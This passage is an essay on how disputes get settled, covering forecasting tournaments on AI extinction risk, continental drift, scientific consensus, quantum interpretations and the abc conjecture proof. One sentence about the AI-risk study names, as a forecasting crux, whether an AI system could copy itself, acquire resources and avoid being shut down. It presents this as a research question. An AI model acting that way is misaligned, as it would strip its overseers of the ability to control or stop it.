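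Karnofsky calls the record of the three science fiction writers "fine". He rates Asimov as impressive, Heinlein as poor and Clarke as somewhere in between, and says none of them seems to have put much work into forecasting. He sees a pattern across several studies in which people get 40 to 50% of their interesting predictions right but often sound much too sure. Muehlhauser stresses this overconfidence. He reads Kahn and Wiener as claiming 90 to 95% confidence in their list of predictions, which would make them grossly overconfident.

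Karnofsky wants to treat accuracy and overconfidence separately, which is reasonable for some purposes. If about half the forecasts on a list come true, the list is useful to a reader who knows that rate. But a reader in 1967 didn't know it and couldn't tell which forecasts to believe. A forecaster's confidence can help mislead someone who has to judge a forecast when it is written.

The harsher view is that well-known futurists were mostly wrong and that generous scoring hides this. The strict scoring that gives Kurzweil 7% gives the physicist Michio Kaku 3% for roughly the first half of his book *Visions* (1997) and Patrick Dixon 10% for *Futurewise* (1998). Kurzweil's few correct predictions were mostly safe, such as that no economic collapse would end growth. On this view, the futurists failed because they knew their subjects superficially, extended fast-growing trends without asking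 what drove them, and seldom reviewed their mistakes. People with deep knowledge did better, such as the Microsoft executives who foresaw in 1990s memos how important the web browser would become.

That diagnosis is plausible, but the successful cases come from people remembered for being right, so they can't show how often deep knowledge leads to accurate forecasts. The larger comparisons are also inconclusive. Wise found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the field being forecast. In Tetlock's data, specialists were more accurate on only one of the two subjects.

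Karnofsky has a stake in the answer, since he uses the record to argue that people should take forecasts about advanced AI seriously. His weaker conclusion is easier to accept than the claim in his title. The studies show that some people can foresee some things decades ahead. The accuracy of careful long-range forecasters is otherwise unknown, because hardly anyone in the past wrote down precise forecasts with probabilities and a baseline to compare them with.

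### The tournament

Scoring can't help with forecasts of human extinction. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score them, and if it hasn't happened by 2100, those who thought it likely may say humanity was lucky. So in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, tested whether argument could bring informed people closer to agreement.

Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear war, climate change or existential risk in general (the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged these into mixed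 teams, and in the last stage each mixed team read another's arguments.

The institute designed the rewards to make participants persuade each other honestly. Participants earned money for accuracy on questions that would soon have answers, and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For questions about the distant future, it rewarded them for predicting what the other participants would say. This gives people a good reason to study the other side's arguments, but it can't reward someone for being right when the others are wrong.

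*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports the tournament's results. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI specialist put it at 3%, about eight times as high. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. The two groups' forecasts barely converged after four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to persuade each other.

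The tournament is a much stronger test than a survey of philosophers. Participants had time and money at stake, they read the other side's reasons, and many had proven skill at changing their minds in response to new information. But they had shown that skill on questions that were resolved quickly. Superforecasters were apparently as hard to persuade as anyone else when the only new information was another person's argument.

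The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already think a danger is large have more reason to become experts on it, much as believers have more reason to specialise in the philosophy of religion. The experts' estimates therefore can't count as independent support for their view.

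### Two months on one disagreement

One explanation for the failure was that participants had too many topics and too little time for each. In 2023 the institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. Everyone in the concerned group was an expert on the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent about 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant about 31.

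For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked both groups to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but the concerned group's odds were still over 200 times the sceptics', down from over 300.

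The researchers then asked what might change people's minds if argument didn't. Participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their view of the long-run risk. For each crux, they estimated how likely a "yes" was and how high they would put the risk after a "yes" or a "no". These estimates show how much the gap should shrink, on average, once the answer is known. One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about one percentage point of a gap of roughly 20.

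Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against two: that participants had not engaged with or understood each other's arguments, and that the groups expected different things in the next few years. They found moderate evidence for the other two. The groups expected different things in the longer run, such as how quickly AI would become very powerful and how well people would respond. They also seemed to differ in general outlook. Sceptics started from how seldom anything drastic happens and wanted strong evidence before expecting it, while concerned participants gave more weight to arguments about what would happen if people built something more capable than themselves.

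This evidence is suggestive at best, because the study had only 22 participants and the diagnosis is based largely on their own accounts. It does fit another result from the study. When the question covered the next thousand years and included severe harm short of extinction, such as a collapse in population or wellbeing, the groups' medians were 40% and 30%. So the sceptics also saw a serious risk from AI, and most of the disagreement was about how soon the harm would come and whether it would end in extinction.

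This kind of disagreement is more like the one over Newcomb's problem than a dispute about next year's inflation. When people disagree about how much weight to give a general argument relative to how events usually go, they have no shared procedure for settling it, and more of the same discussion probably won't give them one.

### What happened by 2025

The tournament also asked short-range questions. If one camp proved clearly better at predicting the next few years, outsiders might have some reason to trust its forecasts for 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of these questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, and that there was no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on these questions and how high they rated the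 long-run risks.

The groups did differ on AI. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports the probability each group had given to the results that AI systems achieved on three standard tests. The table's figures for the International Mathematical Olympiad are the probabilities of an AI winning gold by 2025, which AI systems did that July.

| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
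|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The averages, which Longterm Wiki also gives, are 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. Both groups expected too little progress, and superforecasters were further off. Experts gave each result two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. Because all four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, their combined weight is much closer to that of a single result than to the roughly 65 to 1 in the experts' favour that multiplying the ratios would give if the results were independent.

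That counts in the experts' favour on the speed of AI progress, but it is weaker evidence about extinction. A sceptic can admit that she underestimated the pace and still think a catastrophe is very unlikely. In the adversarial collaboration, different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement. Someone with the opposite view could reply that a forecaster who was surprised four times in three years should be less sure of a figure like 0.38%. Both responses are reasonable, so the scoring did not settle the dispute about extinction risk.

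Experts have since repeated the mistake. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute judged from recent test results that the median member of its expert panel was substantially underestimating AI progress. In spring 2026 it also asked when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Experts gave a median chance of 80% that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, their median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

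Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same answer on timing. The panel and the tournament had different members and asked different questions, so their agreement isn't evidence that one side persuaded the other. Both groups may also be wrong in the same way, since both had underestimated progress before.

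## Continental drift, a scientific dispute that data settled

Nothing anyone can observe today will show who is right about extinction risk, so it's hard to say which forecasters judged the arguments better. Geologists once had a dispute that looked just as hard to settle. They argued for about fifty years over whether continents move, and most of them, especially in America, were wrong. Measurements of the sea floor then settled the matter within a few years, so we can now grade the earlier judgements.

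### What Wegener offered

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, presented his theory of continental drift in 1912 and expanded it into a book in 1915. He proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass, Pangaea, and had since moved apart. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, a review of the scholarship on the case, describes his evidence. The coastlines of Africa and South America fit together, and very similar sequences of sediment occur on both sides. Fossils on the two continents are alike up to a certain period and much less alike afterwards. About 280 million years ago, glaciers also left debris in South America, southern Africa, India and Australia, including in areas that are now hot deserts. Wegener's map grouped these places around the South Pole, and this argument impressed even his critics, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred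 Wegener (1880-1930)*.

He also had good timing, because the leading European theory had just failed, as the historian Naomi Oreskes explains in *Continental Drift*. According to that theory, the Earth shrinks as it cools, and land that once joined the continents had collapsed to become ocean floor. But the folds in the Alps implied an impossible amount of shrinking, and physicists found that radioactivity supplies the Earth with new heat. Gravity measurements also showed that continents float on denser material (geologists call this isostasy), so a continent could not sink. The fossils suggested that the continents had been connected, and sideways movement explained how without requiring any land to have sunk.

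Wegener made serious mistakes too. He thought continents ploughed through the ocean floor, driven by forces that his critics rightly called far too weak. He also thought North America and Europe had finally separated in the most recent geological period, but they did so tens of millions of years ago. Geologists had to judge a theory that was right in its central claim and wrong in many details.

### Why geologists rejected it

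Oreskes says it is false that geologists rejected drift because nobody could say what would push a continent through solid rock. This is the usual explanation, and Gould gives it in *The Validation of Continental Drift*. Several geologists had proposed mechanisms, and others debated them seriously. Around 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes argued that radioactive heat makes the rock beneath the crust circulate very slowly, rising at mid-ocean ridges, sinking at deep trenches and carrying the continents along. Geologists now accept something close to this. Many of Holmes's readers thought he had found the cause, but opposition to drift stayed as strong as before.

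The philosopher Rachel Laudan supports Oreskes with two comparisons. Geologists accepted isostasy because the evidence was overwhelming, even though it conflicted with the physics of a solid Earth just as drift did. In the late 1960s they also accepted plate tectonics, the modern theory of moving continents, without knowing what force moves the plates. The lack of a good mechanism surely made Wegener less credible, but it probably wouldn't have stopped geologists from accepting drift if they had found the rest of his case strong.

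Oreskes gives three other reasons for the hostility in America. One is that geologists there prized the "method of multiple working hypotheses", which meant considering several explanations at once and using observations to choose among them. Wegener seemed to have picked his theory first and looked for support afterwards.

American geologists were also committed to one version of isostasy, in which mountains stand high because their rock is lighter, not because the crust is thicker there. Two American surveyors, John Hayford and William Bowie, had used it to predict the effects of isostasy across the United States very precisely. Moving continents would squeeze the crust and thicken it in places, which this version didn't allow, so American geologists rejected drift and kept the model.

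The third reason was that geologists used the present to interpret the past. If a rock held fossils of tropical species, they inferred that the climate had been tropical. That inference was no longer reliable if continents had moved and changed the climate around them.

The case is uncomfortable because none of these reasons is foolish. It is good advice to consider several hypotheses and to trust a model that predicts well. Oreskes also stressed in a 1988 article that Wegener's evidence consisted of similarities between coasts, rocks and fossils, and that how striking a similarity seems depends on the observer. It would have been reasonable to suspend judgement on that evidence.

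In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed that narrow strips of land had once linked the continents and later sunk. American geologists widely accepted this idea, although the only evidence for the strips was the fossils they were supposed to explain. If geologists had held this theory and continental drift to the same standard, they would have doubted both.

Some geologists probably resisted drift because they had a stake in the existing theory. In 1928 R. T. Chamberlin complained that to believe Wegener, geologists "must forget everything which has been learned in the last 70 years". The sociologist John Stewart later compared geologists' views of drift up to the 1950s with their careers. Those who had published more were more hostile to it, and those trained outside the earth sciences were friendlier. Stewart blames the hostility on investment in orthodoxy, but people who had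 published more may also have known more objections.

He also found that geologists who knew the rocks of the Southern Hemisphere tended to favour drift. This is easier to explain by evidence than by interest, since the best evidence for drift was there. Few North Americans worked on that evidence, as NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* points out, so most of them weren't studying the problems that drift would explain.

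### What argument achieved without new data

By the early 1930s, some scientists had reached the right answer and roughly the right mechanism by argument, but the field had not agreed on either. In 1937 the South African geologist Alexander du Toit published a thorough synthesis of the geological evidence, but it had little effect in North America. Oreskes says the matter then rested for two decades.

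Historians disagree about how well the two sides argued. Many think the papers against Wegener at a 1926 symposium in New York gave good grounds for rejecting any theory of moving continents. *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that the papers did not, and that Americans had discussed drift extensively before the symposium.

Holmes's and du Toit's arguments for continental drift were harder to judge at the time than they seem in hindsight. Other bold theories also had able defenders, including the theory that continents moved apart because the whole Earth was expanding. Scientists who accepted every theory that explained as much as drift did would have accepted some false ones.

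### Stripes on the sea floor

New data arrived in the 1950s but didn't settle the question at first. When lava cools, it keeps a faint magnetic record of the direction of the Earth's field. British physicists used old rocks to work out where the magnetic pole had been, and found that rocks from Europe and North America gave different paths for the pole. The paths matched if the two continents were assumed to have once been joined. Keith Runcorn, who had explained such results by a wandering pole, came to accept continental drift.

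Most geologists were not convinced by the magnetic evidence for continental drift. Dan McKenzie, one of the founders of plate tectonics, later defended their caution. The argument relied on untested assumptions about the Earth's ancient magnetic field, and a rock's magnetism shows its past latitude but not its longitude. He wrote that long chains of reasoning are rarely correct in the earth sciences.

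Around 1960 the American geologist Harry Hess revived Holmes's idea in a new form. He suggested that new sea floor forms at the mid-ocean ridges and spreads outward, so the continents ride along with it and don't have to plough through it. Geophysicists had meanwhile found that the Earth's magnetic field sometimes reverses direction. Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain and Lawrence Morley in Canada saw how to test the two ideas together. If rock forms at the ridge while the field keeps reversing, the sea floor should carry parallel stripes of normal and reversed magnetism, mirrored on either side of the ridge.

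The spacing of the stripes should also match the dates of the reversals. The field last reversed about 780,000 years ago. If the floor moves away from the ridge at 4 centimetres a year on each side, the first boundary should lie about 31 kilometres out. At the same speed, the boundary from a reversal twice as old should lie twice as far out. The idea ruled out nearly every pattern the ships might have found. Vine and Matthews published it in 1963, after two journals had rejected Morley's paper.

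In April 1966 Walter Pitman showed a meeting of American geophysicists a magnetic profile that the research ship Eltanin had recorded across a ridge in the South Pacific. The two sides of the profile were almost perfect mirror images. Their spacing fitted the dates of reversals in Earth's magnetic field, which others had worked out by different methods, and supporters of fixed continents couldn't explain the match. That November Lynn Sykes reported that earthquakes along the faults between ridge segments showed the kind of movement that Tuzo Wilson had predicted a year earlier from sea-floor spreading.

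This evidence still left room for argument. According to a colleague, the geophysicist James Heirtzler at first thought the Eltanin profile too perfect and attributed it to electric currents deep in the Earth. The magnetic stripes all but ruled out fixed continents, but the profile fitted an expanding Earth about as well as it fitted moving plates. Stripes show that new sea floor forms, not that old floor sinks elsewhere. Geologists chose among the remaining theories partly on other grounds. The historian Homer LeGrand thinks supporters of expansion lost partly because they were few, had little standing and were inactive in the crucial years.

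Rachel and Larry Laudan explain both the long stalemate and its quick end by scientists' different standards for accepting a theory. Some accept a theory once it explains many known facts, and others want it to predict something new. A field agrees only when a theory satisfies its strictest members, and the magnetic stripes met their standard. McKenzie instead stresses how clear the ocean data were. Both probably mattered. The older magnetic evidence also came from new measurements, but only specialists could follow it, whereas anyone could see that the Eltanin profile was symmetrical.

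### Who changed their minds

The physicist James Trefil says that scientists gave up the idea that continents are fixed in less than five years once they had the data. In April 1967, the magazine now called Science News reported that some geologists found the evidence "formidable" while others didn't yet count it as proof (reprinted in Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance*). Helmut Weissert, a student in Zürich in the late 1960s, told the European Geosciences Union that his university had no course on plate tectonics and that its professor of Alpine geology thought the theory didn't work for the Alps.

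Matthew Nitecki and colleagues (1978) surveyed American geologists about a decade after the Eltanin profile and found that 87% considered plate tectonics at least fairly well established. Most American geologists had rejected continental drift a generation earlier. In the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, philosophers did not reach 87% agreement on any question.

Some geologists may have accepted plate tectonics too quickly. Xavier Le Pichon, who helped build the theory, recalls in *The "revolution" of Plate Tectonics* (2019) that geologists set aside contrary observations and adopted it before anyone had demonstrated it. Ursula Marvin described a bandwagon in 1973. Ships drilling into the sea floor from 1968 onward soon found further support for the theory, because the oldest sediment above the rock was older at sites further from a ridge.

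Senior scientists tended to accept continental drift first, which fits poorly with the physicist Max Planck's view that a new theory wins because its opponents die and a younger generation grows up with it. The sociologist Peter Messeri (1988) used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to date when each began to work on the assumption that continents move. The few who did so before 1966 were much further into their careers than their colleagues, by 19 years on average among those who had switched by 1963. Younger scientists became the quicker converts only after opinion had turned. Messeri's explanation is that senior people risk less by backing an unpopular theory.

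Planck may still be partly right about how a field chooses its questions. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in those fields, while people who had never worked with them published roughly 8% more, and this new work was unusually likely to become highly cited. The researchers found little sign that the eminent scientists had actively blocked rivals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge them, so agreement within such a field can partly reflect who chose not to enter it.

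### Measuring consensus elsewhere

Physicists still disagree about what quantum mechanics means and have had no equivalent of the Eltanin profile to settle the question, so geology may have been unusually lucky. To find out how often scientific disputes end in agreement, we need a way to detect agreement in many fields without interviewing everyone.

The sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman devised a way to measure scientific consensus in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010). They collect the papers on a claim, such as that smoking causes cancer, and link each paper to those it cites. A computer then divides the network into groups of papers that mostly cite each other. They measure how strongly the network is divided by its "modularity", which is the share of citations that stay inside a group minus the share expected by chance.

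Suppose there are two equal groups and 100 citations, 90 of which stay inside a group. Chance would give about 50, so the modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If only 55 stay inside, the modularity is 0.05. Shwed and Bearman adjust modularity for the growth of the literature and track it over time, on the theory that the groups stop mattering once everyone treats a claim as settled. A grant summary on Grantome reports that internal divisions declined in six cases that now count as facts, including that coffee does not cause cancer and that smoking does cause it.

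Shwed and Bearman's *Symmetry Is Beautiful* describes three routes to scientific agreement. Smoking researchers in the 1950s kept returning to old questions, while climate researchers quickly used recent answers to ask new ones. Research on autism and vaccines showed a flat pattern, because the criticism came from outside the field and was irrelevant to the research.

The method needs no expert to judge who is right, but its results can reflect things other than agreement. Jeroen Bruggeman, Vincent Traag and Justus Uitermark objected that a citation may endorse a paper or attack it. Specialisation can also look like dispute. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* found that modularity in HIV/AIDS research mostly rose over two decades, but fell sharply when the journals began to put discipline-like labels on their articles, a change that can't have settled any question about HIV.

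A related problem is that counting the papers that endorse a theory can understate how widely it is accepted. Skeptical Science's *Is the climate consensus 97%, 99.9%, or is plate tectonics a hoax?* describes a check of 331 geology papers. None rejected plate tectonics, but only 29% of the abstracts endorsed it even implicitly. The rest took no position, presumably because geologists no longer see any need to.

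Asking scientists directly avoids this. In June 2023 Peter Vickers and colleagues emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries and asked whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 6,807 who answered, the great majority agreed. Nearly two-thirds of those invited didn't answer, and we can't learn much about scientific opinion in general from one easy question. But the survey is simple to repeat, so researchers could eventually use it to track opinion on a live dispute from start to finish.

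### Settled core and disputed frontier

Agreement on the cause of COVID-19 shows little about how well scientists judge new work. The sociologist Stephen Cole (1983) compared fields from physics to sociology and found no consistent difference in how much researchers agreed about recent work. Reviewers of grant proposals, for example, disagreed roughly as much in the natural sciences as in the social sciences. This supports Frances's claim that philosophers and physicists disagree to a similar extent about their open questions.

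Many published scientific results also fail when other scientists repeat the work. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported replications of 100 psychology studies. It found statistically significant effects in only 36% of the replications, compared with 97% of the original studies. A later project repeated experiments from influential cancer biology papers and found effects that were typically 85% smaller. A failed replication doesn't prove that the first result was false, since the second team may have been unlucky or changed something important. But when replications fail this often, a single paper isn't enough to settle a question.

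Researchers can partly predict which findings will fail to replicate. Michael Gordon and colleagues (2021) pooled four projects in which social scientists bet on whether published findings would replicate. If a final market price above 50% counts as a prediction that a finding would replicate, the markets were right about 73% of 103 findings. About half of the findings replicated, so giving the same answer every time would have been right about half the time. Asking the same people directly was almost as accurate as the markets.

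This is one of the better records of expert judgement in the cases so far, and the experts judged finished work only by reading it. But the question was narrow, and the strength of the original statistics also predicted the outcome, so some forecasters may have relied mainly on that. They could also learn from earlier replications what a weak finding looks like, whereas arguments about free will have no such results to learn from.

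Researchers can reach different conclusions even from the same data. Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams ran over 1,200 statistical models. About 58% of the models showed no clear effect, 25% showed that immigration reduced support, and 17% showed that it increased support. Differences in the teams' expertise and in more than a hundred recorded choices they made explained very little of the variation in results.

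Political views may explain some of the disagreement between teams. George Borjas and Breznau later reanalysed the experiment and found that teams that favoured immigration tended to report more favourable effects. Natural scientists also reach different results when data are messy. When 70 teams analysed the same set of brain scans in 2020, no two used the same procedure, and they often disagreed about which hypotheses the scans supported.

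The advantage of the natural sciences therefore lies mostly in work that researchers no longer dispute. Cole found that physics and chemistry textbooks drew mainly on results that were many decades old, while sociology textbooks cited mostly recent work. Van Inwagen similarly describes physics as a frontier with a large settled territory behind it. Physicists seem to agree about new work no more than sociologists do, but later tests sort their claims, and students learn the ones that survive.

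Some claims enter that core without having passed such tests. A survey of American geologists in 1935 would have found a strong consensus that continents do not move.

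## Quantum mechanics and the abc conjecture, disputes inside physics and mathematics

Scientists may agree more than philosophers because they can test their claims, or because they are different kinds of people with different training. Comparing whole fields can't separate these explanations. It helps more to look at disputes where physicists and mathematicians lacked their usual checks. Physicists have argued for a century about what quantum mechanics implies about the world, and number theorists have argued since 2012 about whether a very long proof of the abc conjecture is correct.

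### The same predictions from different pictures

Quantum mechanics describes an object by a wavefunction, a mathematical expression that changes over time according to an equation Erwin Schrödinger found in 1926. Physicists calculate the probability of each measurement result by squaring the weight the wavefunction gives it. If an electron's wavefunction gives "up" a weight of 0.6 and "down" a weight of 0.8, they should see "up" 36% of the time and "down" 64%.

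Interpretations differ over what the electron is doing. On the Copenhagen interpretation, which goes back to Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, the electron is neither up nor down until someone measures it, and the measurement makes the wavefunction "collapse" to one result. On Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, the wavefunction never collapses. Each result happens in a different branch of the world, and the physicist in each branch sees only one. In David Bohm's theory, particles always have exact positions and a wave guides them, so results look random only because nobody knows exactly where each particle started. On epistemic interpretations, the wavefunction summarizes what someone knows or expects.

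All of these give 36% and 64%, because each either keeps the standard calculation or was designed to reproduce it. To tell many worlds from collapse, an experimenter would have to recombine the two branches, including the instrument and everything it had disturbed, and look for interference between them. Physicists do this routinely with single electrons, but nobody can do it with a laboratory containing a physicist. A few rivals are easier to test. Theories of spontaneous collapse, for example, change Schrödinger's equation slightly, so experiments on larger objects could detect the difference.

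### What physicists believe

The results of conference polls on how to interpret quantum mechanics evidently depend on who is invited. Schlosshauer, Kofler and Zeilinger (2013), in *A Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics*, polled 33 people, mostly physicists, at a 2011 conference in Austria. Of these, 42% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation and 18% many worlds, and nobody chose Bohm's theory. 58% thought personal philosophical prejudice played a large role in the choice. Norsen and Nelson (2013), in *Yet Another Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics*, asked the same questions at a conference in Germany, where 63% chose Bohm and 4% Copenhagen. Norsen and Nelson attributed this to an invitation list that favoured people with views like Bohm's.

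Nature surveyed a larger group in 2025, emailing more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics. About 1,100 replied. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reprints the results: 36% favoured Copenhagen, 17% an epistemic interpretation, 15% many worlds, 7% Bohm, 4% spontaneous collapse and 4% a view on which quantum states describe only relations between systems. The chance that two randomly chosen respondents gave the same answer is therefore about 0.2, within the range of 0.13 to 0.27 for philosophers on normative ethics. The physicists had more answers to choose from, which makes the comparison a bit unfair to them.

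Only 24% of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct, and the others called it adequate or merely useful in some circumstances. Those who chose Copenhagen, the largest group, also disagreed about the wavefunction, with 29% saying it is something real and 63% saying it is only information about probabilities.

Physicists who have studied the matter also disagree. Among respondents who had done research on the foundations or philosophy of quantum physics, only 20% chose Copenhagen, and specialists have not settled on another view. They may also have disliked Copenhagen before they became experts, just as many philosophers of religion believed in God before they took up the subject.

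Four polls give a rough idea of the trend, none of which drew on a conference of Bohm's sympathisers. *Has Anything Changed?* (Jedlička, Kos and colleagues, 2025) collected the results of the 1997 and 2016 polls.

| Poll | Respondents | Copenhagen | Many worlds | Bohm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference in Maryland, 1997 | 48 | 27% | 17% | 8% |
| Conference in Austria, 2011 | 33 | 42% | 18% | 0% |
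| Physicists at eight universities, 2016 | 149 | 39% | 6% | 2% |
| Nature's survey, 2025 | about 1,100 | 36% | 15% | 7% |

The samples differ too much to reveal small shifts, but they show no movement toward a common answer over 28 years. *The measurement problem, measured* (CERN Courier, 2025) reports that Nature's respondents were divided at every career stage, so a new generation isn't about to agree on one either. These results suggest that when physicists can't test a claim, they disagree about as much as philosophers do.

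### How Bell made part of the question testable

Albert Einstein believed that particles have definite properties before anyone measures them, and he argued in 1935 that quantum mechanics must therefore be incomplete. For almost thirty years the question looked like a matter of taste. Many physicists thought that the mathematician John von Neumann had proved in 1932 that no theory of such hidden properties could match quantum mechanics. The philosopher Grete Hermann pointed out a dubious assumption in von Neumann's argument in 1935, but hardly anyone noticed. In 1952 Bohm published a theory of the kind that von Neumann was thought to have ruled out.

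In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a way to test Einstein's view. Bell assumed that particles have their properties whether or not anyone measures them (realism) and that nothing done to one particle can instantly affect another far away (locality).

A later version of his argument, from 1969, needs only simple algebra. Two experimenters a long way apart each receive one particle from an entangled pair, which means that a single wavefunction describes both particles together. Each experimenter chooses one of two settings on her instrument and records +1 or −1. If Einstein was right, the first particle carries a fixed answer to each setting, *A*₁ and *A*₂, and the second carries *B*₁ and *B*₂. Now consider this sum:

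*A*₁*B*₁ + *A*₁*B*₂ + *A*₂*B*₁ − *A*₂*B*₂ = *A*₁(*B*₁ + *B*₂) + *A*₂(*B*₁ − *B*₂)

Since *B*₁ and *B*₂ are each +1 or −1, one bracket is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The sum is therefore 2 or −2 for every pair, and its average over many pairs can't be more than 2. The experimenters can measure only one of the four products on each pair, but they can estimate each product's average from many pairs and combine the results. For well-chosen settings, quantum mechanics predicts a total of about 2.83.

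Experiments since the 1970s have repeatedly given values above 2. In 2015 a team in Delft measured 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20, using electrons 1.3 kilometres apart and a design that closed the main loopholes in earlier tests. This ruled out local realism, the combination Einstein had hoped for, unless the particles' properties are correlated with the settings the experimenters will choose, a possibility that a few physicists defend.

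The experiments did not show which assumption to give up. Bohm's theory gives up locality but keeps realism. Copenhagen and the epistemic views give up realism, and supporters of many worlds deny that a measurement has only one result. In Nature's survey, 39% said action at a distance is real, and the rest disagreed or were unsure. Alain Aspect and Anton Zeilinger shared a Nobel Prize in 2022 for this line of work. Scientific American reports that at a meeting in 2025, Zeilinger said there is no quantum world, and Aspect replied that he disagreed.

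Bell's result is still the most encouraging case here for progress on conceptual questions. Two of the century's best physicists had failed to settle their dispute by argument, and Bell found that it had a consequence others could measure. Nobody knew this beforehand, so a question's looking purely philosophical today is weak evidence that it will stay that way.

### The proof that split number theory

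Mathematicians normally settle disputes by checking the proof, and the abc conjecture has been the most severe recent test of that method. The conjecture concerns whole numbers *a* + *b* = *c* with no common factor. It compares *c* with the product of the different primes that divide any of the three. The product is usually larger than *c*. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, and their product is 330. Exceptions are unusual, but 5 + 27 = 32 is one, because the product is 30. The conjecture says that for any exponent above 1, even 1.01, *c* exceeds the product raised to that power in only finitely many cases. Many other results about whole numbers would follow from it.

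In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a proof of the abc conjecture based on his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory. The proof ran to about 600 pages, and other number theorists could not follow it. According to *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020), many of them believed it anyway because of his reputation, and workshops in the following years failed to spread understanding of it.

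The German mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited Mochizuki in 2018 and concluded that there was no proof. They objected to one step, Corollary 3.12 in the third of his four papers. Mochizuki works with many copies of the same mathematical objects and compares a quantity calculated in one copy with the same quantity calculated in another. Scholze and Stix argued that if one keeps consistent track of how the copies correspond, the inequality he needs becomes empty. Mochizuki answered that they had simplified his theory by merging copies that have to stay separate.

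The papers appeared in 2021 in a journal that Mochizuki edits, but its other editors accepted them without his involvement. Publication changed few minds, and Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that most of the field considers the conjecture open and the theory flawed, and that hardly any experts want to discuss it in public.

Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, argues in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025) that Mochizuki never showed that the distinct structures he needs exist, and that Scholze and Stix were wrong to infer that they can't exist. Joshi says his own work supplies them. In *The status of the Scholze-Stix Report* (2024), he complains that mathematicians accepted the objection without fully understanding the theory it rejects. He has an interest in saying so, but the complaint is plausible. Few people have worked through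 all 600 pages, so many mathematicians probably trusted Mochizuki's reputation at first and Scholze's later.

Two groups are now trying to settle the dispute by computer. Project LANA, at ZEN University in Japan, began full-scale work in 2024. Many of its members still could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it when the project issued its interim report in July 2026 (ZEN University, *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory*, 2026). The project suspended judgement because it couldn't tell whether the proof has a gap or its members don't understand it well enough. Mochizuki's *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) offers outline code for the disputed step. Neither group has produced a checked proof, and the dispute is still about the same few lines after fourteen years.

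### What Lean can settle

Both groups use Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks mathematics written in a formal language. A user writes the definitions, the claim and the proof, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. A user can mark a missing step with the word "sorry", and Lean will continue with a warning, so anyone judging a finished proof has to look for these gaps and for added assumptions. Most users build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

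Formalizing a proof is laborious because mathematicians normally leave out steps that their readers can fill in. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long. The Lean version that Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote in 11 days has 13 million lines, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*.

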